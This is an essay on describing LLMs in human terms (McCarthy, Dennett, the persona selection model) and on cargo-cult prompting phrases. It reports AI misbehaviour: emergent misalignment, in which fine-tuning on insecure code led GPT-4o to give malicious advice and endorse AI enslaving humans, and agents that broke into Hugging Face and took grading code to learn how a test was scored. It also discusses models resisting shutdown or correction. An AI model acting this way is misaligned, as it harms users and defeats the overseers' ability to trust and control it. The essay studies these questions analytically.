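McDermott's test is still a good one, and some descriptions of LLMs pass it. For example, the feature for 6 plus 9 in Claude 3.5 Haiku started as an anonymous component, much like G0034, and the researchers tested its name by experiment. This case also weakens Mitchell's objection to the word "learning". She disliked the word because machines often couldn't apply what they had learned in one context to another, but this component was useful well beyond sums.

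The word "reasoning" is a less reliable description of the text a model writes before its answer. If developers had given that text an arbitrary name, such as "G0034 text", they would have had to show for each kind of case that it functioned as reasoning. Often they could have, because models solve harder problems when they write it. But Lindsey and colleagues found cases in which the text didn't match what the model was doing, and a reader who knows only the name "reasoning" won't suspect the mismatch.

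### McCarthy's defence of beliefs

John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", defended using human words for machines. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) argued that saying a machine has a belief is legitimate if the statement gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. By the first standard, a thermostat can believe that a room is too cold, but few people need to say so, because they can see how a thermostat works. McCarthy thought mental words would be most useful for systems whose structure people know very incompletely, which is a fair description of an LLM.

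He also asked why anyone would talk of beliefs when they had the whole program in front of them. Several of his answers anticipate the trouble with Dullien's sum over undesirable texts:

- People often can't observe the program's present state directly.
- A simulation may be a billion times too slow.
- A statement about beliefs may cover cases that no finite number of simulations would reach.
- Beliefs and goals may be easier to follow than the details of the code.
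- They may be the best way to say how two programs differ.

Another of McCarthy's reasons applies less well to LLMs. He expected a program's beliefs and goals to be close to the structure its designer had in mind, which would help with debugging, but nobody designed the procedures that an LLM learns.

McCarthy required a mental description to distinguish the machine's present state from other states it could be in, or from other machines. "The assistant wants to help" is uninformative if people would say it whatever the assistant did. "The assistant takes the user for a doctor" meets McCarthy's condition because the assistant should give different answers if it took the user for a child.

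McCarthy also preferred to ascribe mental qualities one at a time. A machine might have beliefs without having beliefs about its beliefs, and he thought intelligent behaviour didn't require love or hate. So saying that a model knows the capital of France doesn't imply that it can be lonely.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had already given a general account of such descriptions in *Intentional Systems* (1971). Suppose a woman playing chess against a computer has just left her queen where a bishop can take it, and she wants to predict the computer's next move. Dennett describes three strategies she could use, which he calls stances.

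- **Physical stance.** She could trace the electrical signals through every circuit until a move comes out. This would work in principle, but the number of details would defeat anyone.
- **Design stance.** She could read the program, see that it examines every capture and counts a queen as nine points, and conclude that the bishop will take the queen. She would be wrong if a component had failed.
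- **Intentional stance.** She could assume that the computer has information about the position, has the goal of winning and does whatever is most rational. Again she expects the bishop to take the queen, this time without knowing anything about circuits or code. She would be wrong if the program had a weakness, even with every component working.

Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design, which left the intentional stance as the only practical one for an opponent. He thought it was misplaced to ask whether the computer *really* had beliefs, because the opponent makes the same calculation whether she calls them beliefs or "belief-analogues". (Modest inflationism goes further, holding that some systems may really have the states.) The opponent can also change stances without contradicting herself, for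 example by thinking about the machine's circuits if she later repairs it.

On this account, the function view and human words can serve different tasks. An engineer deciding how much randomness to allow in the choice of tokens should think about probabilities. A manager briefing an agent does better to ask what it has been told, what it lacks and what its instructions reward.

Dennett called his method "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing" because it borrows only rationality, perception and action from human life, so it gives no reason to expect jealousy or boredom. The method also requires a system that is well designed for a known goal. A chess computer meets this requirement, but we partly have to guess an LLM's goals, and a model with uneven abilities can make a stupid mistake right after a brilliant step.

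Dennett observes that when a person does something unexpected, we first revise our view of what she knew or wanted, and only later doubt that she is rational. This works well enough among acquaintances. But if we can revise a model's supposed goal after seeing what it did, we can explain any behavior, so a claim about a model's goals is most useful when someone writes it down before the model acts.

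### Five habits in LLM research

Ibrahim and Cheng (2026), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, are concerned more with the methods that researchers don't try because of how they think than with the words researchers use. They began by measuring the words, using the he-or-it comparison that Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues had applied to the public's metaphors. They counted a paper's abstract as anthropomorphic if at least one sentence scored above zero. Among computer science papers that mention a system, network or model, the share with anthropomorphic abstracts rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. Among papers on LLMs, it rose from just over 40% to 48%. In an older archive of work on language technology, it rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022.

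The direction of these figures is more reliable than their size. The chart that accompanies the recent figures has a scale running only from 12% to 30%, which doesn't fit the percentages in the text. The count also depends on length. Suppose that each sentence about a model has a 5% chance of scoring as human-like. A summary with eight such sentences then contains at least one with probability

$$1-0.95^{8}\approx 0.34$$

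and with ten sentences the probability is about 0.40. Two extra sentences per summary could therefore produce the whole rise from 34% to 40%, even if nobody wrote any differently. An earlier study by Cheng and other co-authors, which scored sentences singly, also found a steady rise, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Ibrahim and Cheng then criticise five assumptions and propose something to try instead of each:

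| Stage | Assumption | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Human-like methods work best for models. | Feed in raw bytes instead of pieces of words, and let models do intermediate steps in their internal numbers instead of in English. |
| Shaping conduct | To be safe and helpful, a model must reason about human values. | Write detailed rules for each role, and borrow methods from control engineering to keep outputs within limits. |
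| Evaluation | Tests for people are good tests for models. | Build tests around the weaknesses peculiar to models, and measure how people and models perform together. |
| Explaining behaviour | Human-like behaviour calls for human judgements and intentions. | Treat the behaviour as role-play, and look for its causes in the training. |
| Everyday use | Dealing with a model is like dealing with a person. | Offer structured forms, suggested inputs and guided steps. |

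They want researchers to use both approaches. Human comparisons have led to real advances, such as having models work through problems step by step.

Their advice on evaluation has the best support. They cite McCoy and colleagues, who looked for the weaknesses that training to predict text would cause in LLMs. McCoy's group found that models' success depends on how probable the examples and the tasks are as text, and this was still true of o1, an early reasoning model. If a pupil can count thirty beans, a teacher wouldn't expect them to fail with twenty-nine just because people write that number less often. Describing the model as a text predictor leads us to expect correctly an error that we would miss if we compared it with a person.

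Some of the other alternatives have drawbacks. A model that does its intermediate steps in internal numbers may solve problems better, but nobody can read the steps. Written reasoning, for all its faults, has helped people catch misconduct, and a developer might reasonably accept a slower model to keep it. Control engineering works for a boiler because a gauge provides the measurements it needs, but no equivalent exists for harmful text. Dullien's proposal has the same problem.

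Ibrahim and Cheng also object, fairly, that "hallucination" obscures how a model comes to produce false statements. But they go too far when they add that readers apply the label according to whether an output is useful, not whether it is correct. If a lawyer's AI assistant cites a court case that never took place, the case is invented whether or not the lawyer finds the citation useful.

Their preferred metaphor, role-play, is itself a human word. They admit this but defend the metaphor as more precise than the alternatives, since an actor can speak a villain's lines without being a villain.

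### Assistants as characters

Goedecke defends human words against Dullien on similar grounds. He argues that post-training narrows a model's output to the kind of text one personality might write, so words for personality are the natural way to describe it.

His example is two OpenAI models, 4o and o3, of which he calls 4o "more obsequious". He could say that 4o more often produces sequences that a human would read as obsequious, but he doesn't think anyone would gain by it. Television viewers likewise call a character selfish without adding that a scriptwriter made him up.

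Calling 4o "obsequious" meets McCarthy's condition because the word distinguishes it from other models. The word also helps predict new behaviour. Someone who has seen 4o praise a bad poem should expect it to praise a bad business plan. But the word is a poor guide to why 4o flatters people. Human flatterers usually want something, and it would be a mistake to infer that 4o will stop flattering a user who has nothing to offer.

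In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer a theory of why human words work for describing LLMs. They propose that an LLM learns to simulate many different characters in the first stage of training, because the text it has to predict comes from many kinds of people. Post-training then brings out and refines one character, the Assistant. On this view, a person chatting with Claude is dealing with something like a character in a story the model is generating. The researchers conclude that developers should reason about assistants' psychology in human terms and add admirable AI characters to the training text.

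The theory accounts for some odd behaviour. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter version of the post, reports that Claude once promised to bring snacks to Anthropic's staff in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Anthropic trains Claude to be conversational and warm, but it had no reason to train Claude to describe its clothes. A model writing what a helpful colleague would say next might mention a blazer without anyone having planned it.

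Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity inside the network that control a model's character traits. McDermott would presumably ask how the researchers knew that a pattern deserved its name. They can justify naming a pattern for flattery if turning it up makes the model flatter people more.

Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete an account the theory gives, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition shows one gap. The idea of a character explains quite well why the model said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, since a helpful person who had been to school would say that. But it does not explain how the model actually added them, because such a person would not use an estimate and a table of last digits.

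*A Case for Model Persona Research* defines a persona loosely, as a collection of tendencies that go together, and allows that some of these collections may be peculiar to AI. If so, a developer who relied on her knowledge of people would miss those. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask* makes the related point that the value of improving a model's character through safety training depends on how much of the model's behaviour comes from that character.

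### Bad code and bad character

An experiment from 2025 provides the best case for describing models in human words. Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, an ordinary assistant, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning the hole. The examples contained no general advice or opinions. Yet when the researchers asked the retrained model about other subjects, it sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans. It gave such answers about a fifth of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model almost never did. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

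*Anthropic Proposes Persona Selection Model to Explain AI Assistant Behavior* (2026) notes that the effect goes away in a variation on the experiment where the prompts explicitly ask for the harmful code. The assistant's half of the training text can be the same in both cases, so the harmful code alone doesn't cause the effect.

Under the persona model, in Envisioning's *Persona selection model*'s summary, the harmful examples fit a dark character better than they fit the helpful Assistant, so training shifts the model towards the dark one. Bayes' rule makes the idea precise. Let *M* be a malicious character and *H* a helpful one. After *n* similar examples,

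$$\frac{P(M\mid \text{examples})}{P(H\mid \text{examples})}=\frac{P(M)}{P(H)}\times\left(\frac{P(\text{example}\mid M)}{P(\text{example}\mid H)}\right)^{n}$$

Suppose the odds start at a million to one in favour of the helpful character, and that a malicious programmer slips in a security hole half the time, while a helpful one does so by accident once in a hundred times. Each example with a security hole then multiplies the odds of malice by 50, and after four such examples they favour the malicious character by about six to one. If the user asked for flawed code to show to a class, both characters would supply it, so the examples would not change the odds.

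The numbers are invented, and training adjusts weights rather than choosing between two characters. The retrained model also still gave acceptable answers most of the time, so it had not switched completely to a different character.

The experiment doesn't refute the function view. The formula contains no mental terms, and someone who thinks only in terms of sequences could have predicted the same result by describing an LLM as a mixture of probability distributions, one for each kind of writer.

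But the function view gives no particular reason to divide the text that way. A person thinking about paths through a space of tokens might equally expect training on insecure code to make insecure code more probable and leave everything else alone. A security hole and a wish to enslave humanity share almost no words. They are linked because the sort of person who would create the first is more likely to want the second, and it's hard to see that connection without an idea like malice.

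Supporters of human words shouldn't claim too much here either. Betley and colleagues found the effect unexpectedly, and Marks and colleagues published their theory a year later. The human vocabulary explained the result well afterward, but people who already had that vocabulary hadn't foreseen it. The recommendation to add admirable AI characters to the training text is a better test, because the theory predicts in advance that the additions should improve a model's conduct in situations the stories never mention.

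### What the agents at Hugging Face were after

The choice of words matters more when a model has done something serious, such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. METR investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers.

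In Dullien's vocabulary, an investigator would say that training had raised the probability, in this setting, of commands that tend to turn up information about scoring. This is accurate and doesn't suggest an inner life. But because these commands may look different from one another and are grouped by what they turn up, the investigator could hardly have picked them out without first asking what the agents were trying to get.

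OpenAI could also test METR's description. Telling the agents the scoring rules at the start should make break-ins rarer if they wanted to know how the test was scored, but should make little difference if they wanted the answers. A developer could try this on a sealed network. The same episode provides one further piece of evidence. According to OpenAI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents retrieved private grading code from the company's own research computers on 19 July. That fits an interest in scoring, but grading code may also contain answers.

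Human words can also mislead readers about how independently agents decide. People who read that about 700 agents joined the attack may picture 700 individuals who each thought it over. If the agents ran on the same weights and read the same message board, it was closer to one decision repeated many times. In a human conspiracy of that size, someone with different scruples would probably have reported it. Near-identical agents might not include such a dissenter, so a manager could not count on one as a safeguard.

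Amber Sinha objects to the field's human vocabulary partly because of its effects on law and public concern, and "motive" is an obvious word to object to on those grounds. Courts usually discuss the motive of the accused, so if newspapers report that the agents had a motive, readers may come to see the agents as the culprits and OpenAI as a bystander, or even as another victim.

This is a real risk, but the conclusion doesn't follow from the word. If a man knows that his dog likes to chase cyclists and leaves the gate open, people hold him responsible, not the dog, and they blame him more because he knew what the dog wanted. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Evidence about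 motives could help the state, because a company that has reason to think its agents will look for scoring information can foresee that they may look in places where they have no right to be.

Mechanical language can hide the company's role just as well as human language can. "The system generated an undesirable sequence" uses no human terms for the software, but it also leaves out the people who set up the test, gave the agents their tools and decided how to contain them. For judging responsibility, whether an account of the incident names those people matters much more than whether it uses the word "motive".

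### What people might owe to a model

Goedecke has a second reason for using human words, unrelated to prediction. He points out that people have repeatedly denied inner lives to those who had them. Descartes thought animals were automata, adults have dismissed the inner lives of children, and Americans still routinely judge Black people to be less sensitive to pain. Goedecke doesn't believe that LLMs have an inner life, but he isn't certain and would rather err towards empathy. He also argues, following Kant, that someone who bullies a thing that seems human may damage his own character, whatever the model feels.

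All of Goedecke's historical examples involve people showing too little empathy. A fair count would also include the times people saw minds where there were none, as in storms and statues. Goedecke could reply that this second kind of mistake is less serious, because apologising to a statue does no harm and beating a dog on Descartes's theory does. That reply works as long as being cautious requires giving up little.

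Let *p* be the probability that a model can suffer, *H* the harm that some precaution would prevent if it can, and *C* what the precaution costs. On this simple reckoning the precaution is worth taking if

$$pH>C$$

Nobody knows *p*, and *H* is no easier to estimate. But *C* varies greatly between precautions. A user loses almost nothing by not tormenting a chatbot for fun. A company that refused to retrain or shut down a dangerous model, for fear of hurting it, could put many people at risk. So a person can accept a ban on cruelty and reject a right to continued operation without changing her mind about whether models feel anything.

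The argument is also a better reason to treat models kindly than to describe them in human words. People treat a dead body with respect without saying that it wants anything. A developer could forbid abuse of its models because nobody knows what they are, and still describe them as functions in its technical papers.

Anthropic has adopted a precaution that requires little effort. On 8 October 2026 it announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, effective 12 November. The Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026) reports that the ban covers only extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning whether their interests count for their own sake.

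Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, holds that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. He has since called the protection of model welfare "very dangerous". He argues that if developers tell models in training that their welfare matters, the models will become very hard to control (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake*, 2026).

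This is a prediction about behaviour, so it could be right whether or not models feel anything. It also relies on the kind of reasoning that Marks and colleagues recommend. Someone who thought of a model purely as matrix multiplication would have no obvious reason to expect sentences about its welfare to make it resist being shut down. The expectation comes from knowing how people behave once they believe they have interests to defend. A supporter of model welfare can use the same knowledge to argue the opposite, that a character who expects decent treatment has less reason to resist.

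Anthropic's ban doesn't quite do what Suleyman warns against, because it is a rule for users. But later models may learn about such rules from what people write about them. A developer could measure how much that matters by training two copies of a model, only one of them with added documents about AI welfare, and comparing how often each resists correction in a sealed test. The result would help developers decide how to write about welfare in training text. It would not show whether either copy can suffer, because a model could learn to resist from stories about people whether or not it has feelings.

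## Cargo-cult practice in the use of language models

People who picture a language model as a person sometimes try to motivate it like one. They offer it a tip, threaten it or tell it to take a deep breath, and they share these phrases as techniques. Critics call this cargo-cult practice because it copies the form of a successful method without knowing or testing why the method works.

The expression comes from *Cargo Cult Science*, a speech the physicist Richard Feynman (1974) gave to graduating students at Caltech. He described Pacific islanders who had seen military aeroplanes land with goods during the war. Hoping for more, they built runways, lit fires along them and sat a man in a hut with pieces of wood on his head for headphones, but no aeroplanes came. Feynman compared this to research that follows the visible rules of science but lacks what he considered essential, a thorough honesty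 about everything that might make a result wrong.

His story is mostly inaccurate, according to Ken Shirriff's essay *It's time to abandon the cargo cult metaphor* (2025). Europeans were already writing about these movements in 1919, long before the war. Followers expected ships more often than aeroplanes, and many hoped that their ancestors would return and that white rule would end. Shirriff suspects that the familiar picture comes from *Mondo Cane*, a sensational 1962 film that probably staged its scenes. The popular version also turns a response to decades of colonial mistreatment into a joke about people who misunderstood technology. The movements differed so much that some anthropologists reject the term "cargo cult".

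Shirriff also complains that the metaphor has contradictory meanings. Feynman's cargo-cult science has no chance of working, while cargo-cult programming, which means copying code without understanding it, often does work. In both, nobody has checked which parts matter. A phrase in a prompt can therefore be useful and still be cargo-cult practice if the people who use it don't know whether it does anything.

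### How to test a phrase

Feynman once spoke with a psychology student who wanted to change the conditions of someone else's rat experiment and see whether the rats still behaved the same way. He advised her to repeat the original experiment in her own laboratory before changing anything. Her professor wouldn't let her, because the experiment had already been done. Feynman was also shocked by a physicist who compared his own results for heavy hydrogen with someone else's results for light hydrogen, which came from different apparatus.

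People who follow old prompting advice do much the same. They read that a phrase improved a model's answers in 2023, add it to a prompt for a 2026 model, get a good answer and credit the phrase. They haven't tested the new model without it.

Suppose a recruiter adds "Take a deep breath" whenever she asks for a summary of a job application, because a colleague says it helps. To test the phrase, she could take thirty applications and ask the same model to summarize each one with the phrase, without it, and with an irrelevant phrase such as "It is raining in Leeds", since any extra words might affect the output. She would change nothing else and repeat each request several times. Someone who didn't know which prompt had produced which summary would then count the mistakes. If her phrase leads to fewer mistakes than both alternatives, she has evidence that it helps, even if she can't explain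 why, and if it doesn't, she can stop using it.

### Tips, threats and experts

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School have run tests of this kind on a much larger scale. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) compared polite and commanding prompts. The group's next paper, *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (2025), tested bribes and threats. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) then tested the common advice to tell a model that it is an expert.

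| Report | Wording tested | Models | Questions | Runs of each question per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | "Please" and "I order you" | 2 | 198 | 100 |
| August 2025 | Tips, threats and appeals | 5 | 298 | 25 |
| December 2025 | Experts, laypeople and children | 6 | 498 | 25 |

All three reports used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry on which people with doctorates in the subject score about 65%. The August and December reports added questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question.

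The researchers found almost no overall difference between "Please" and "I order you". The exception was GPT-4o-mini, the smaller of the two models, which answered slightly more questions correctly in most runs when the prompt said "Please". Telling the models how to format their answers mattered more. Without that instruction, both models answered fewer questions correctly in all 100 runs.

Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, had said that models tend to do better under threat. The August report tested threats such as "If you get this wrong, I will kick a puppy!" and offers of a thousand or a trillion dollars, and none reliably improved accuracy. A prompt saying that the model desperately needed money for its mother's cancer treatment raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on MMLU-Pro by nearly 10 percentage points, but the other models showed no such gain. Another prompt, which included an email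 warning that the model would be shut down if it made a mistake, lowered the scores of both Gemini models because they sometimes responded to the email instead of the question.

Giving a model an expert role is more respectable advice, and Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all recommended something like it in their guides. But Basil and colleagues found no expert role that reliably improved accuracy on GPQA Diamond, even when a model given the role of "physics expert" answered physics questions. On MMLU-Pro, expert roles helped only one of the six models, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Its successor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gained nearly 10 points on GPQA Diamond when given the role of a young child who "sometimes mixes things up". When given the role of an expert in the wrong subject, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer in about 11 of 25 runs, usually on the grounds that it lacked the relevant knowledge.

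Roles can make a model less accurate, and those of layperson, young child and toddler often did. *Promptception* (2025), a study of models that handle both images and text, reports that "Act as a Careless Student" cut Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy by 40% on one test, and that the role of computer vision professor also lowered it slightly. One explanation is that a model can imitate someone who knows less than it does, but the word "expert" gives it no new knowledge, and post-training may already have pushed it towards the best answer it can produce.

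This explanation also suggests that roles might help in tasks with many acceptable answers. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for unusual uses of a plastic bottle, with 10 prompts and 100 runs of each. The choice of prompt accounted for 36% of the variation in how original the ideas were, compared with 41% for the choice of model, but only 4% of the variation in how many ideas a model produced. Giving the model the role of a highly creative person was one of the prompts that led capable models to produce better ideas. The study used a single object, and its automatic scoring somewhat favoured longer ideas, though the ranking of the models held up when the researchers adjusted for length.

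So the same sort of phrase can help with brainstorming but not with a chemistry question. Lennart Meincke, who worked on all three Wharton reports, told Knowledge at Wharton that personas matter less for accuracy than they once seemed to, but are "still immensely useful" for shaping the kind of response. All the models in the Wharton tests are old by the standards of late 2026, which is a reason to repeat the tests before applying the results to newer models.

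### Why a useless phrase can seem to work

The March tests also show why people argue about these phrases. On one question, GPT-4o answered correctly 61 percentage points more often with one wording than with the other. On another question, the other wording did better by 63 points. Someone who had tried only one of these questions would have been sure that politeness helps or that it doesn't, depending on which question they tried.

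A likely reason is that on such questions the scores for two answers are nearly tied. Suppose the tokens for answers A and B have equal scores, so that each has a probability of one half. Any change to the prompt changes the numbers passing through the network. If an added "please" happens to raise A's score by one point, A's probability goes up to 73%, whether or not A is correct. On the next question the same word may favour the wrong answer. If $p_i$ is the chance of a correct answer to question *i* without the phrase and $q_i$ the chance with it, the average effect over *N* questions is

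$$\bar d=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(q_i-p_i)$$

and this can be close to zero while individual differences are huge. The two largest differences in the March tests, +61 and −63, average out at −1. A user could only exploit the good ones by knowing in advance which questions they were, and the Wharton researchers found no way to predict that.

Random variation makes things worse. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, and a tester runs it *n* times with a phrase and *n* times without, the difference between the two success rates will typically be off by about

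$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

When *p* is one half, the typical error is 7 percentage points for 100 runs and 14 for 25 runs. A difference of 61 points after 100 runs is far too large to be luck, if the runs were independent. The August report's largest swing on GPQA Diamond, 36 points after 25 runs, is weaker evidence, because luck alone would produce about three gaps that big among 198 questions that a model answered correctly half the time. To reduce the typical error to 2.5 points, so that a real improvement of 5 points would stand out, a tester needs 800 runs of each prompt, which hardly anyone who recommends a phrase online has done.

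Most users also try a new phrase only after a bad answer, which makes the phrase look more effective than it is. Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question correctly 60% of the time. A user gets a wrong answer, adds an offer of a tip and asks again. The tip does nothing, but it will appear to have fixed the problem 60% of the time. Feynman complained about an advertisement that said Wesson Oil doesn't soak through food. The claim was true, but the advertisement left out that no cooking oil does at the right temperature. Someone who reports that a tip produced the right answer similarly leaves out that repeating the question unchanged would have worked just as often.

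Users are especially likely to make this mistake if they don't know that the same prompt can produce different answers. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 students at King's College London use Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser. Many believed that repeating a question later would produce the same answer, as long as Copilot's sources hadn't changed, but that rewording it would produce a different one. Anyone who believes both will attribute every change in the answer to the wording.

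Almost every participant had a strategy for prompting Copilot, but the strategies conflicted. Some wrote prompts that were as detailed as possible, while others kept them short because they thought Copilot missed details in long ones. They had learned these rules by trial and error, from friends and from social media, and none mentioned using the company's own instructions. When Copilot failed, they often blamed themselves for not having written a better prompt. Users who explain every failure this way will never treat one as evidence that their strategy doesn't work.

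People tend to share their successes, which skews the evidence further. If 1,000 people each try a useless phrase on five questions, and the model has an even chance of answering each question correctly, about 31 of them will see five correct answers in a row. If those 31 post about it and the rest don't, a newcomer will find dozens of sincere recommendations and almost no complaints.

### An incantation that worked

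Some odd phrases in prompts do improve a model's answers. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic word problems, and an OpenAI model's accuracy on one set of problems rose from about 18% to 79%. With "Abrakadabra!", one of the other phrases they tried, accuracy was about 16%, so the improvement didn't come from merely adding words.

There is also a good explanation for why the phrase can help. A model can do only so much computation per token, and writing out the steps spreads the problem over many tokens. If this is right, the phrase should stop helping once models write out steps without being asked.

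Later tests fit that expectation. In *Promptception*, prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning improved the accuracy of proprietary models by about 10%, but had no noticeable effect on models with downloadable weights. In the Wharton group's June 2025 report, asking reasoning models to think step by step, which they do anyway, brought little or no gain in accuracy and made them slower.

A technique can therefore become a ritual without anyone changing it. People who added the phrase in 2022 were using the best-tested trick available, but it no longer serves its purpose in prompts for reasoning models. Those who still paste it into every prompt would have known when to stop if they had understood why it worked.

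### Fortune-telling with DeepSeek

In 2025 many young people in China began using DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, to tell their fortunes. For *Divination by Prompt* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues collected 23,340 comments about this from the social network Xiaohongshu and interviewed 26 users and six professional diviners. In a typical prompt, the user tells DeepSeek that it is a top master of Bazi, a system for reading a person's fate from the date and hour of birth, and orders it to follow the system strictly. In other prompts, users ask for the luckiest minute to pay for a random draw in a video game. For most topics, people asked for, shared or discussed prompts in between 10% and 25% of the comments.

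About 43% of the comments expressed belief in the readings, 18% expressed disbelief, and the rest were neutral or unclear. People who think fortune-telling is nonsense rarely join such discussions, so these figures are weak evidence of what young Chinese people in general believe.

Much of the apparent accuracy probably comes from the Barnum effect, people's tendency to accept a vague description as a precise account of themselves. Users also remember correct answers better than wrong ones. One woman told the researchers that DeepSeek was almost always right about whether her boyfriend had got a traffic ticket. Sometimes it replied that the police might have spotted him but were too lazy to write one, an answer that fits any day without a ticket.

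Many of these users do run tests. They put the same question to DeepSeek in separate conversations, or compare its reading with Gemini's. Some gave up after getting three different answers in three tries, while others took agreement between models as proof. But agreement only shows consistency, and two models trained on similar books about Bazi could agree on a reading that has nothing to do with the person's life. A better test would be for users to enter a stranger's date of birth and see whether the reading fits them just as well. Or ten friends could remove the names from their readings, shuffle them and each try to pick out their own. If the readings contain nothing personal, each friend has a one in ten chance of choosing correctly.

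When a prediction fails, believers often blame the prompt or try another model. Some noticed that DeepSeek had miscalculated their birth charts. They concluded that DeepSeek was bad at Bazi, but they kept believing in Bazi itself.

The readings seem to change people's plans less than one might fear. *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (2026) reports that users mostly took the readings as support for what they already wanted to do. One participant put off resigning because the reading matched their existing worries.

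### A defence of prompting as magic

Two anthropologists, Malefyt and Artz (2026), consider the comparison with magic a compliment. In *The Magical Power of Words in Large Language Models*, they argue that writing a good prompt is a form of ritual, though they explicitly leave out spirits and the supernatural. They liken prompts to what the philosopher J. L. Austin called performatives, utterances that perform an act instead of describing one. When a judge says "I now pronounce you husband and wife", the words change the couple's status. Malefyt and Artz argue that a skilled writer's words similarly bring about a change through the model.

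They divide the ritual into three parts: clear and specific language, context, and the right sequence of steps. Instead of writing "Help me plan a trip to London", a user should say that a family of four is visiting for a week in July and likes West End shows and Indian food.

This is good advice, but it doesn't take magic to explain why. The longer prompt contains facts that any travel agent would also need. The comparison with a wedding also fails in an important way. The judge's words work because a community has agreed to treat them as binding when a judge says them. A prompt works the same way whoever types it, and people can't make a useless phrase improve a model's answers about chemistry by agreeing that it does.

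Malefyt and Artz also claim that the quality of the output "depends entirely" on the force of a carefully constructed prompt, but in the plastic bottle study the choice of model mattered slightly more than the prompt, even for originality. Their own tool for analysing interviews opens by telling the model that it is an expert qualitative researcher, and they credit these words with turning it into one. The Wharton tests don't rule this out for interviews, since they covered only questions with a correct answer. But Malefyt and Artz compare a bare request with a long prompt that also supplies a theory, a goal and a format, so any improvement could come entirely from those additions and not from the line about the expert.

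They borrow from the anthropologist Stanley Tambiah the idea that people should judge magic by whether it produces good results, not by whether it is true. That is a sensible standard for prompts, but it still requires testing, because nobody can tell whether a ritual produced a good result without knowing what would have happened otherwise.

### Where the rituals come from

Critics of magical and human-like language say that it causes cargo-cult practice. The evidence supports a weaker claim.

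Cargo-cult practice doesn't require such language. Programmers copied mysterious lines of code into their programs long before chatbots existed, and they knew they were dealing with machines. Seymour and colleagues recorded only one strategy that rested on a comparison with people, which was to ask Copilot as one would ask a person. The beliefs that it misses details in long prompts and that the same question always gets the same answer are about a mechanism, and the second fits a database much better than a person. In *LLM prompt superstitions*, the pseudonymous blogger ava reports hearing that "Take a deep breath" makes a model more thorough because developers deliberately built in the effect, which is a rumour about ordinary engineering.

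The fortune-tellers further complicate the critics' case. Professional diviners, who had the most magical view of their craft, dismissed DeepSeek as lacking spiritual power, though they also had customers to lose. Many enthusiasts described its readings in terms of algorithms and big data, which made fortune-telling sound more scientific. Belief in Bazi clearly mattered, but people can hold that magical view of fate while regarding the chatbot as a calculator.

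Opacity and random output are enough to explain why a useless phrase survives. Users can't look inside the model to see whether the phrase did anything, and good answers follow it often enough that people keep using it. Comparing models with people probably does more to determine which phrases users try in the first place. For example, the idea of offering a model a trillion dollars comes from thinking of it as a person who wants money. The same comparison also suggested "Let's think step by step", which a teacher might say to a pupil. That idea was excellent, but it took experiments to distinguish it from the several useless ones.

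None of these studies assigned descriptions at random, so they can't rule out a larger effect. A researcher could describe the same model to one group of beginners as a function and to another as a wise assistant, then let both groups work with it for a week. Both would have access to a list of popular phrases known to have no effect. If the second group kept using more of these phrases than the first, that would support the critics' view.

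Magical language may have more influence in organisations, where managers can benefit from looking modern whether or not a tool works. *Through the magic lens* (2025), an article on management language, argues that managers perform AI "as magic", which makes its advance seem inevitable. Ed Zitron's polemic *Cargo Culture*, from June 2026, mocks enthusiasts who feel obliged to run coding agents in loops whenever their usage limits reset. Neither source can establish how many firms adopt AI for show. To find out whether it is doing so, a firm could give a tool to half its teams, chosen at random, and compare the work the two groups finish. Counting how many employees use the tool wouldn't show whether it helps them.

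## Misplaced trust and what explanation does to it

Critics of magical and human-like language also say that it leads people to misplace their trust in LLMs. The usual standard for whether trust is well placed is calibrated trust, which means relying on a system more when it is more likely to be right.

Suppose a user asks an assistant 100 factual questions and 90 of the answers are right. She can look up the truth about any of them in ten minutes. From memory alone she would get 60 right. The outcome depends on what she does with the answers:

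| What she does | Right answers in the end | Time spent checking |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 90 | None |
| Accepts none and relies on memory | 60 | None |
| Accepts none and looks everything up | 100 | 16 hours 40 minutes |
| Checks 20 answers at random | About 92 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
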